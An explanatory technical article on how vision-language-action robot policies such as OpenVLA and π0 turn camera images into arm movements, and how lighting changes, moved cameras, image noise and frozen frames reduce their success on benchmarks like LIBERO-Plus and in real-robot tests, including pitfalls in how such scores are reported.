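# Robot policies that act on camera images: what degraded vision does to vision-language-action models

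## How a vision-language-action policy turns images into movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs arm movements. Most VLA models start as vision-language models, networks that learn from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train these networks further on recordings of robots at work. In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, so a VLA model is also called a VLA policy.

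A single vision-language-action policy can handle many objects and instructions without a separate program for each, but it depends on its cameras for almost all its information about those objects. Dimmer light, a knocked camera, a smear on the lens or a stalled video stream can all change the network's input, and the arm may then move somewhere else. How far it strays depends on how the policy processes images and on its training data.

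### One control cycle

A typical tabletop robot has two cameras. The scene camera stands beside or above the workspace and shows the whole table. The wrist camera is mounted on the robot's hand and shows the last few centimetres between the fingers and the object. At the start of each cycle, the policy receives a current image from each camera it uses.

A vision encoder cuts each image into small patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters that many later experiments use as a baseline, turns a single scene image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patch vectors. Its encoder combines SigLIP, which supplies features related to meaning, with DINOv2, which supplies finer spatial features (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A small network, the projector, then converts the patch vectors into the format the language model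 uses for input words. The language model processes the image patches and instruction words together as one sequence. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) presents a software platform for building VLA policies that uses the same division into encoder, projector and language model for one or more camera views.

The last part, the action head, produces the movement. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) sorts action heads into two families, discrete and continuous. OpenVLA's is discrete. An action has seven components: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each component into 256 bins, and the language model picks a bin for each much as it would pick the next word of a sentence.

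The continuous family includes π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, attached a smaller network to the language model and trained it by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. The head begins with random numbers in place of a movement and pushes them, step by step, towards a movement that fits the images:

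$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t)$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the partly formed movement, $o_t$ is everything the policy has received (images, instruction and joint angles), and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which to change the movement. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten steps turn pure noise into a usable movement.

Neither kind of head has an output that means "this picture is unusable". The encoder, projector and language model process a black image like any other, and the head still outputs a movement.

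A vision-language-action policy usually outputs movement as an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted in one call. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses $H$ for the number of actions in each prediction. The robot executes the first $E$ of them, where $E$ is the query interval, and then the policy takes new images and predicts again. For π0, $H$ is 50. On robots that carry out 50 actions a second, Black and colleagues executed 25 before the next prediction, so the arm moved for half a second on one set of images. On two slower arms, which carry out 20 actions a second, they executed 16, which took 0.8 seconds.

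The computer was fast enough for a shorter interval. One full prediction from three camera images took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the language model's pass over the observation and 27 for the ten flow steps. OpenVLA, by contrast, predicts only one action per image, at about six actions a second.

Long chunks can improve performance. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed OpenVLA to predict eight actions at once and had the robot execute all eight before using the next image. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 76.5% to 90.2%, and on the longest tasks from 53.7% to 86.5%. They think chunking helps the policy capture how actions follow one another and reduces the build-up of small errors, but the experiment also changed the decoding method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chunk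 length. With longer chunks, each image also determines more movement, and the actions may be out of date by the end of a chunk. On a real two-armed robot, the same team executed chunks of 25 actions at 25 actions a second, so the robot moved for a full second before using a new image.

### The models that recur

Besides OpenVLA and π0, five other models turn up again and again in experiments on degraded vision.

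OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA retrained by Kim and colleagues. It outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. The full version also takes a wrist image and the robot's joint state as input, which raised the average success rate on those simulated tasks to 97.1%.

π0.5 is the successor to π0. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, trained it on a wide mixture of robot and web data and had it clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that the training data did not contain. The line has continued since: *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a later version with a larger language model and the same kind of flow-matching head.

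SmolVLA (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) is small enough to train on a single graphics card. It keeps only 64 visual tokens per image, a quarter of OpenVLA's count.

NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open 3-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots, in April 2026. It joins a vision-language model to a diffusion action head, and its early training used 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands.

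X-VLA (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles data from many different robots with "soft prompts", small sets of learned numbers that let one network adjust to each data source.

These models differ in size, training data and number of cameras, so when one performs better than another in dim light, for example, there is rarely one obvious cause.

### What the robot knows without its cameras

Many policies also receive proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint angles, hand position and gripper opening. It comes from sensors in the arm, so it stays correct when a camera fails. SmolVLA compresses it into a single token alongside the image and word tokens, and π0 receives a vector of joint angles.

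Proprioception gives the position of the robot's hand but not of the objects around it. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of losing sight of each in simulation by erasing either the robot or the objects from one camera's image. Proprioception partly made up for a missing view of the robot, but it could not restore task success when the objects disappeared from the wrist view, even with the scene camera still working. Not every policy can fall back on proprioception; the paper notes that the version of π0.5 released for the most common simulated benchmark does not use it.

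Relying more on joint readings isn't always better. Kim and colleagues watched RDT-1B, another VLA policy, try to scoop ingredients into a bowl on a real two-armed robot. In some trials it missed the bowl and went on pouring into empty space. They suspected that the policy relied too heavily on its joint readings and too little on the image. They did not test this by removing the joint readings, but it fits the recorded behaviour, because the arm was in the right posture for pouring and only the cameras could show that the bowl was elsewhere.

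### Why feedback can help or harm

A VLA policy runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the next image shows. If the hand comes down a centimetre to the left of a cup, the next image shows the gap, and a capable policy can correct it. Kim and colleagues saw π0 do something like this on the same two-armed robot when it failed to grasp a green pepper and tried again.

The loop can also make an error grow. If the hand drifts slightly, the next image differs slightly from anything in the training data. The next prediction is then a little worse, so the hand drifts further and the following image differs even more. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between two distributions of observations, known as covariate shift. Training minimises the policy's error on the observations in the demonstrations, $d_E(o)$, but the robot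 has to act on the observations its own behaviour produces, $d_{\pi_\theta}(o)$.

A degraded image can start this drift and can also remove the information the policy needs to correct it. After a moment of glare in an otherwise good stream, the policy may predict one poor chunk of actions, then recover once it receives fresh images. It can't recover this way from a persistent fault, because every new prediction starts from another bad image, and the arm has moved since the last good one.

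### Learning from demonstrations

Whether a policy can recover depends largely on how it learned. VLA policies mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the images, the joint readings and the movements. Training then adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the recorded movements. In the form that Black and colleagues use for π0.5, the aim is

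$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\ \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations, $o_t$ the images and joint readings at one moment, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ the action chunk that followed. The simplest version of this approach is behaviour cloning: supervised learning with the demonstrator's action as the right answer.

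In their work on π0, Black and colleagues pointed out that training only on high-quality demonstrations does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes, because such demonstrations rarely contain any. They therefore trained π0 first on more than 10,000 hours of varied robot data, which includes corrections, and then on a cleaner set.

The formula also measures only how closely the predicted movements match the demonstrated ones, not which visual cues the policy used to produce them. If the scene camera never moved during the recordings, a cup at a given spot on the table always appeared at the same pixels. The policy can then learn "object at these pixels, arm to this position", which works until someone moves the camera. If the lighting never changed either, the policy can come to rely on colours and shadows that depend on it, for example by identifying a mug by a particular shade of red.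 Engineers call these rules shortcuts, and training doesn't penalise them because they reproduce the demonstrated movements.

There is direct evidence that policies take shortcuts. On the two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues found that their policy could rely on incidental visual cues and neglect the instruction. Without an extra component that mixes the instruction into the visual features, it went for the object named in the instruction only 33% of the time, no better than chance among three options. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the test conditions of simulated tasks in their benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*. They found that many policies coped with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object itself was in a new place, and concluded that the policies had memorised positions. The order of the cameras can also matter. The public recordings used to train SmolVLA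 had inconsistent names for their camera views, and Shukor and colleagues had to sort the views by hand into top, wrist and side because the confusion was harming training.

The web images in a model's early training probably help it cope with degraded vision, since they show objects under many kinds of light and from many angles. But robot training also changes the network that holds this knowledge. The OpenVLA paper reports that the vision encoder had to be retrained on robot data to get good control, although leaving its weights alone might have better preserved the robust features it had learned from the web. The paper suggests that the original encoder may have missed spatial detail that precise movement requires.

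Narrow training data causes these shortcuts, and broader data can weaken them. π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes after training on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in many real homes, along with a much larger share of other data. But most experiments on degraded vision use policies whose final training was on a small, uniform set of demonstrations.

Very often that set is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects on a table or in a kitchen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and provided 50 human demonstrations for each task. Robustness researchers mainly use four suites of ten tasks:

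- LIBERO-Spatial varies where things are. The robot must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location.
- LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot has to pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout the same and varies what the robot has to do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10, contains tasks with longer sequences of steps.

The simulator counts a run as a success when a few conditions hold, such as the bowl being on the plate. It does not check how the bowl got there, so a run can still count if the arm knocks over a bottle on the way. The standard test also uses the same camera and lighting as the demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% on LIBERO is a score of this kind, and a policy that relies heavily on shortcuts could achieve it.

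### Four places where vision can go wrong

Many kinds of faults can degrade vision, and it helps to sort them by where they occur between the scene and the policy.

| Where the fault arises | What changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The light, the background, or an object between the camera and the workspace | Someone switches off the ceiling lamp |
| The camera's position | The viewpoint, while the scene stays the same | A cleaner bumps the camera stand |
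| The image signal | Noise, blur, dirt or compression, while the scene and the viewpoint stay the same | A greasy fingerprint on the lens |
| Timing | Images arrive late, or one old image keeps repeating | The Wi-Fi stalls and the last picture stays on |

Different faults can produce nearly the same image. A nearly black image may mean that the lights are out, that a worker's hand is over the lens, or that the camera has died. The hand will probably move away in a moment, but a dead camera won't recover. Some faults also affect only one of the two cameras. A bump to the scene camera's stand leaves the wrist view unchanged, whereas a power cut that darkens the room affects both.

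Timing faults differ from other faults because the image itself can be flawless. A frozen image can be sharp, well lit and taken from the right place, so it would pass a check on image quality alone, but it still shows the arm where it was before it moved. Benchmarks have been slower to cover timing faults. The seven factors that Fei and colleagues vary include light, background, camera viewpoint and sensor noise, but not late or repeated images.

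## How robustness to visual change is measured

To measure the effect of a visual change, researchers take a task that a policy can already do, alter one condition and run the policy again. They call this controlled change a perturbation. The policy's weights stay the same, so the fall in success rate (the share of trials completed within the time limit) shows how much the change matters. A perturbation benchmark repeats this over many tasks and changes, usually in a simulator, where a script can shift a camera or recolour a lamp thousands of times without changing anything else.

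A robustness score depends heavily on which visual changes the benchmark's designers chose and how large they made them. Many papers from 2026 report scores on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark.

### Inside LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered versions of 40 LIBERO tasks, 500 for each combination of the four task suites and seven kinds of change. They ran several policies on these versions, removed the ones that all or nearly all policies solved, and balanced the rest across 21 finer types of change, which left 10,030 versions.

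| Kind of change | What differs from the demonstrations | Variants | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Distance, angle or direction of the scene camera | 1,599 | 62 |
| Robot start pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 1,550 | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the image | 1,601 | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new place | 1,525 | 30 |
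| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 | 30 |
| Instruction | The same task in other words | 1,537 | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 1,076 | 23 |

The last column averages the losses of the ten policies in the first study, which used the 14,000 candidates. Moving the camera and changing the arm's start pose caused by far the largest losses. On the finished benchmark, OpenVLA succeeded on 15.6% of variants and OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the ten, succeeded on 69.6%. Both scored far higher on standard LIBERO.

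A small drop in success can mean that a policy ignores the input that was changed, as OpenVLA-OFT did with reworded instructions. The policies seemed to cope well with rewording, so Fei and colleagues tried giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went for the original object.

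Fei and colleagues also sorted the LIBERO-Plus variants into five levels of difficulty by counting how many of four reference policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each one. The levels run from Level 1, which all four solve, to Level 5, which none solves. They don't measure the physical size of a change, so a large change can still count as easy. For example, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated in *HOMEWARD* that the camera had turned by a median of 13.8 degrees in the Level 1 camera variants.

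### When two things change at once

In a real workplace, faults often come together. Whoever knocks the camera may also have moved it in front of a different wall. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and defined a compositionality gap to describe the result. Let $D_i$ be 1 when change $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and likewise for $D_j$. Then

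$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(D_i, D_j \mid \text{success}) = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11})$$

Suppose a policy runs equally often with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Then $p_{11}$ is the share of all successes that come from runs with both changes, $p_{10}$ is the share from runs with only change $i$, and $p_{01}$ is the share from runs with only change $j$. A negative gap means that the two changes together do more damage than their separate effects predict.

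Take a new background and a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of runs with the background change, 57.3% with the camera change and 37.7% with both. With neither, its standard LIBERO score of 97.1% can serve. The four rates add up to 277.85, so:

- the share of successes with both changes is 37.7 / 277.85 = 0.136
- the share with a new background is (85.75 + 37.7) / 277.85 = 0.444
- the share with a moved camera is (57.3 + 37.7) / 277.85 = 0.342
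- the gap is 0.136 − 0.444 × 0.342 = −0.016

The effect is larger than it looks from the number. When only the background changes, the policy keeps 88% of its successes. If it kept the same share when the background changed after a camera move, it would succeed in about 51% of runs with both changes. It actually succeeds in 37.7%.

All 15 pairs had a negative gap. The gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in 12 of them, and the three exceptions all involved light. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policy's internal features mix the different changes together. Success rates alone can't confirm that explanation, but they show that scores for single changes overestimate how well the policy performs in a room where several things have changed.

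But the gap compares proportions, so a negative value doesn't mean that the joint loss exceeds the sum of the two losses. The policy succeeded in 19% of runs when the camera was moved and the start pose was new. Combining the two losses as proportions gives an expected success rate of 23%, while subtracting both from 97.1% would leave nothing.

### Does the right movement change too?

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that only alter the picture, such as moving the camera, from changes that also require the arm to go somewhere else, such as moving a cup. Its scheme, ★-Gen, classes a perturbation as visual if it changes the images at the start of the task, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A perturbation can be more than one of these,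 and the scheme divides the combinations into 22 axes. Light and blur share one purely visual axis, while camera position and partial occlusion share a second purely visual axis.

Some LIBERO-Plus categories mix changes to the picture with changes to the required movement. The layout category includes extra objects, which may change only the picture, and displaced targets, which change the required movement. A new start pose changes both, so a policy that fails there may have planned badly even though it saw the scene correctly. ★-Gen's visual test uses only the first images, so it does not cover a camera that freezes halfway through a task.

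Gao and colleagues used the scheme in two real-robot case studies, with more than 1,600 trials over 14 axes. The open-source VLA policies often performed poorly under semantic changes, despite training on web-scale text.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in a similar way. It extends the original Colosseum, a 2024 benchmark with 20 tasks for one arm, to 28 tasks for one or two arms. Of its 19 perturbations, 11 are visual, four change the language, three change object size or starting position, and one applies everything at once. A faster simulator allows 200 episodes for each pairing of task and perturbation.

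Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that learned only from the benchmark's own demonstrations. Visual changes cut ACT's success by about 29% on average, with either one arm or two, and cut π0.5's by 8% with one arm and 10% with two. But ACT did better when nothing changed, succeeding in 29.2% of one-armed and 44.5% of two-armed runs, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Reporting only the drop in success would have hidden this difference. They suspect that π0.5 is more robust to visual change because of its web training and larger image encoder, though the two policies also differed in their training settings.

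### Scores in late 2026

Policies have improved a great deal on LIBERO-Plus since the first study. The table gives published success rates in percent.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 71.4 |
| E2EWAM | 98.4 | 84.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 87.8 |

World-action models learn to predict future images, or features of those images, together with actions. Examples are E2EWAM, from *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), ΔWAM, from *ΔWAM* (2026), and the model in *Flex-π* (2026), which scored 10.3 points above a rival's 78.3%, or about 88.6%.

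The standard scores of the lower four policies were poor predictors of their results on LIBERO-Plus. Total scores also obscure large differences within each policy's results. X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT have totals less than two points apart, yet X-VLA succeeds on 89.7% of start-pose variants and 23.4% of camera variants, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 31.9% and 56.4%. The better choice between them therefore depends on whether the robot's camera is likely to move. The policy in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) scores 85.0% overall, with more than 91% on three of the suites but 66.0% on the longest tasks.

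ΔWAM's lead over π0.5 is doubtful. The paper defines the total score as all successes divided by all trials, but weighting ΔWAM's seven category scores by the benchmark's published counts gives about 82.8%, not the reported 87.8%. That would place ΔWAM below π0.5. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, almost exactly its published total.

Comparison tables often mix results from several laboratories. *Faster-WAM* (2026), for example, takes its baseline scores from two other papers. Copied scores can also differ between papers. The policy VLA-JEPA scores 77.9% in the ΔWAM table and 79.5% in the E2EWAM table.

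### One policy, 15.8% and 68.0%

Reported success rates differ most for π0 when the camera moves. Fei and colleagues reported 15.8% in their first study and 13.8% on the finished benchmark, while Lyu and colleagues reported 68.0% on that benchmark's 1,599 camera variants.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the written instruction. The program released with LIBERO-Plus builds each instruction from the variant's file name, so the policy receives the task followed by a string such as "view 0 0 100 2 352 initstate 0". When Lyu and colleagues ran the same π0 checkpoint both ways, it scored 14.8% with the extra text and 68.0% without it.

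The researchers also tested two other possible causes, the rendering method and the random seed. Rendering images in software instead of on a graphics card changed π0's score by at most about three points on any suite. Across three random seeds, its average score was 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

The stray text did much less harm to the other policies. Removing it raised OpenVLA-OFT from 58.2% to 62.5% and π0.5 from 69.4% to 76.5%. Because the harm was uneven, removing the text moved OpenVLA-OFT from far ahead of π0 to behind it.

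*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found this stray text well beyond the camera variants, in 8,493 of the 10,030 instructions, all except the deliberately reworded ones. In a rerun listed by *ΔWAM*, π0's total rises from 53.6% to 69.4%. Most of the gain comes from camera changes (13.8% to 61.0%) and start-pose changes (6.0% to 40.8%), so the stray text had probably lowered π0's two worst scores.

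The general pattern still holds, though. Even with clean instructions, OpenVLA succeeded on only 3.6% of camera variants. *MOSAIC-VLA* (2026) reran π0.5 on 160 variants of each kind of change. The policy solved 153 with altered light, but only 121 with a moved camera and 117 with a new start pose.

Some later papers guard against the problem. *MiniWAM* (2026) strips the extra text and records the exact version of the benchmark's code. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) reports results with and without the text, and its repair for unfamiliar backgrounds helped in both cases. Comparing policies within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies, as long as every policy gets the same instructions.

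Software faults can also corrupt the images. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) traced corrupted frames in 20 of 3,600 baseline episodes to a memory-handling fault in robosuite, a widely used simulation package.

### One attempt per variant

A LIBERO-Plus score normally comes from a single attempt at each variant. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 8,027 successes in 10,030 attempts for a version of the ABot-M0 policy, and points out that this result can't show whether the policy would solve the same variant twice.

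The 10,030 attempts come from 40 base tasks, and variants of one task share its scene and goal. The standard error of an 80% total score is therefore probably larger than the 0.4 points it would be if the attempts were independent. Lyu and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks. Their method for correcting a moved camera's view raised OpenVLA-OFT's success by 15.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 22.9. The gain is clearly real, but its size is much less certain than it would be if their 1,599 attempts were independent. A two-point lead between policies from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

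### Training on the benchmark's own changes

A high score is also easier to reach when the training data contains the same kinds of change as the test. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. The exact settings differed from those in the test, for instance by five degrees in camera angle. Success on camera variants rose to 92.8%, from 55.6% for their baseline version. Success on start-pose variants, a kind of change missing from the new data, was only 30.3%.

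Lyu and colleagues then tested the retrained policy on camera changes from outside LIBERO-Plus. In their runs, it scored 95.7% on the benchmark's own camera variants but 68.2% on long tasks with the camera swung around the workspace. The unmodified policy scored 33.7% on the same tasks, so the training generalized somewhat, though less than the benchmark score suggests.

For this reason, the E2EWAM paper leaves out a competitor called UniWAM, whose developers had fine-tuned the tested version on LIBERO-Plus. After such training, a policy's score measures how well it handles kinds of change it has practised, rather than how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

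### From the simulator to a real bench

The strongest support for the simulated pattern comes from a real-robot test. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 real demonstrations for each of ten tasks. They then ran each task 30 times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 2,100 trials.

| Condition | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.7 |
| Different background objects | 29.0 |
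| Different light | 26.3 |
| Different table texture | 25.7 |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7 |
| Camera moved | 13.3 |
| Different arm start pose | 5.7 |

Changes to start pose and camera position again reduce performance the most, and stray text from file names could not have caused that here. Each average covers 300 trials, which is enough to distinguish the effect of camera movement from that of lighting, but not the effect of lighting from that of table texture. The policy performed poorly even before anything changed, so these figures provide little evidence of how a highly reliable policy would degrade.

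Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the real scenes in a simulator, each from a single photograph, and ran the same policies there. Simulated and real success rates across the ten tasks had a correlation of 0.887. This comparison measured task difficulty under normal conditions and did not test whether the simulator predicts which perturbations are harmful.

Morgan and colleagues compared the effects of visual perturbations in simulation and reality. They trained ACT on five real tasks and tested it under six perturbations, none of which moved the camera, and one unchanged condition, with 20 trials for each combination of task and condition. Simulation predicted absolute success poorly, explaining about half of the variation ($R^2 = 0.49$). It predicted relative losses better. When they divided each score by the score without perturbation, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage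 points on average.

Both comparisons between simulator and hardware used a single type of policy. They give some reason to trust simulator results on which tasks are hard and which changes reduce performance, but they don't test whether the policy that ranks first on LIBERO-Plus would also rank first on a real robot.

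## Changes in light, exposure and background

New lighting was among the less harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus and in Zhang and colleagues' real-robot tests of π0.5. But lighting can change in very different ways. Switching off half the ceiling lamps darkens the whole scene, low sun casts a hard shadow across the table, and a red sign in the window makes a white mug look pink. A camera can compensate almost completely for uniform dimming, but much less for the shadow or the red light.

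### From the lamp to the pixel

A lamp's intensity sets the brightness of the image, and its colour tints every surface. Its direction determines where shadows fall and where shiny objects show highlights, the bright spots that move when the lamp moves. Surfaces also reflect light onto one another, so a lamp affects parts of the scene it does not directly light.

For *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a curtained box with eight programmable lamps. Their robot replayed the same recorded movement under each setting, so only the light differed between recordings. In a task with red, green and blue cubes, a cube could almost disappear when the lamp matched its colour. In another task, they varied the illuminance (the amount of light falling on a surface) from 140 to 1,400 lux. Silver objects looked very different across this range, while matte black ones hardly changed.

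The underlying physics is simple, because light from separate lamps adds up. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are two lamps and $\mathcal{T}$ describes how the scene's shapes and materials turn light into an image, then

$$\mathcal{T}(L_1 + L_2) = \mathcal{T}(L_1) + \mathcal{T}(L_2)$$

The brightness from two lamps adds in raw sensor readings but not in the 8-bit images that most policies receive, because cameras compress brightness with a gamma curve before storing it. With a typical gamma of 2.2, a pixel that has a value of 128 out of 255 under either lamp alone has a value of about 175 under both, not 256.

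The 8-bit scale also causes clipping, where everything too bright for the chosen exposure becomes 255 and everything too dark becomes 0. No later adjustment can recover the lost detail, such as the edge of a white plate inside a patch of glare.

### What the camera corrects, and at what cost

Most small robot cameras have a fixed lens opening, which leaves three main controls. Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light for each image. Gain amplifies the resulting signal. White balance scales the red, green and blue channels so that a grey surface looks grey under yellowish or bluish light. In automatic mode, the camera measures its recent images and adjusts the settings for the next ones.

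Automatic exposure lags behind changes in the scene. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), a paper on cameras for robot navigation, notes that this delay causes problems when light changes quickly, and that some newer controllers are designed to predict the next exposure instead. Even a perfect controller can set only one exposure for the whole image. If half the table is in full sun and half in deep shade, the range of brightness may be too wide for the sensor, and one half will clip to pure white or black.

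Longer exposure also blurs movement. Suppose a camera uses a 2 ms exposure in normal light. If the light falls 11.5-fold (about 3.5 stops, since each stop is a factor of two), the camera can restore the original brightness by exposing for 23 ms. A hand moving at 0.3 m/s travels 0.6 mm in 2 ms but about 7 mm in 23 ms, which is enough to smear the edge of a gripper finger.

The frame rate also limits exposure time, to 33 ms at 30 images a second. A camera that needed 10 ms before would now need 115 ms, so it would have to lower its frame rate or raise its gain.

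Gain amplifies noise along with the signal, though it adds no blur. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects $n$ photons on average fluctuates by about $\sqrt{n}$. With 11.5 times less light and the same exposure time, the ratio of signal to this noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{11.5} \approx 3.4$, and gain cannot restore it. *E-VLA* (Zhai, 2026) cites noise and blur as reasons to add an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames.

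White balance also works poorly under a pure red lamp, because the green and blue channels receive almost no light and scaling them up mostly amplifies noise.

### Light and texture in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus leaves out these camera adjustments. Fei and colleagues changed the simulated lamp or its shadows and fed the rendered image directly to the policy. They took new room textures from a collection of 950. The table gives success rates in percent from their first study.

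| Policy | Unchanged | New light | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

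Under new light, the models lost 30 points on average, with individual losses ranging from 6 to 72. The three that lost the most, OpenVLA, WorldVLA and Nora, use only the scene camera. OpenVLA-OFT also lost more under new light without its wrist camera (27 points instead of 11). The wrist camera made no such difference when the background changed, and the scene-only version lost only 3 points. Stray file-name text in the instructions may have lowered some of these scores.

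Newer policies have little left to gain on the light variants in LIBERO-Plus. *MambaAct* (2026) reports 95.2% on them, compared with 73.5% on image noise. But this result applies only to the kinds of light in that benchmark, and harsher lighting in the same simulator reduces performance far more.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, added a spotlight with adjustable colour, intensity, height and beam width to LIBERO and tested SmolVLA in 500 runs per suite and condition. With random spotlight settings, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 81.2% to 15.4% on the Spatial suite and from 89.4% to 7.8% on the Object suite. When a program searched for the most harmful settings, the rate fell to zero on all three suites tested. OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial fell from 84.0% to 1.6% under a spotlight found by the same kind of search.

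Standard LIBERO turns off shadows and reflections, and SmolVLA had trained without them. The researchers turned them on for every test, including those without a spotlight, so these effects alone can't explain the fall in success under the spotlight. Colour probably accounts for much of it. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale, the same SmolVLA policy succeeded in 0% of Spatial runs and 10% of Object runs. It had trained without any colour variation, which makes it sensitive to colour changes.

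### A real room, 11.5 times darker

A real camera can compensate for a large change in room lighting before the image reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations and ran them on a low-cost SO-101 arm. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux and, the next day, ten more at about 45 lux with the balls in the same positions.

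| Policy | Successes, normal light | Successes, low light | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

Illuminance at both camera positions fell about tenfold, but the average pixel value in the recordings fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. After undoing the gamma curve, Cowling estimated that the front images had lost about 7% of their linear light and the wrist images about 38%. Both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance, which most likely compensated for the rest of the drop. The wrist images showed no extra motion blur once he allowed for their lower brightness. He couldn't assess noise, because video compression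 had removed most of it from the recordings.

The experiment doesn't show that these policies can work from dark images, because they never received any. It also had no comparison with locked exposure, which would have directly tested whether the camera's automatic exposure explained the results. The low-light condition replaced lamps with screened daylight, so the colour and direction of the light changed along with its brightness. The one person who scored the attempts knew which condition was running. SmolVLA succeeded so rarely in normal light that its success rate had little room to fall.

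The sample is also small. Cowling estimates a 2.4% chance that the true average drop is 20 points or more, but a 19% chance that it is 10 points or more. An accidental repeat shows how noisy ten attempts are. Diffusion Policy again succeeded in seven of ten low-light attempts, but the outcome matched the first block at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

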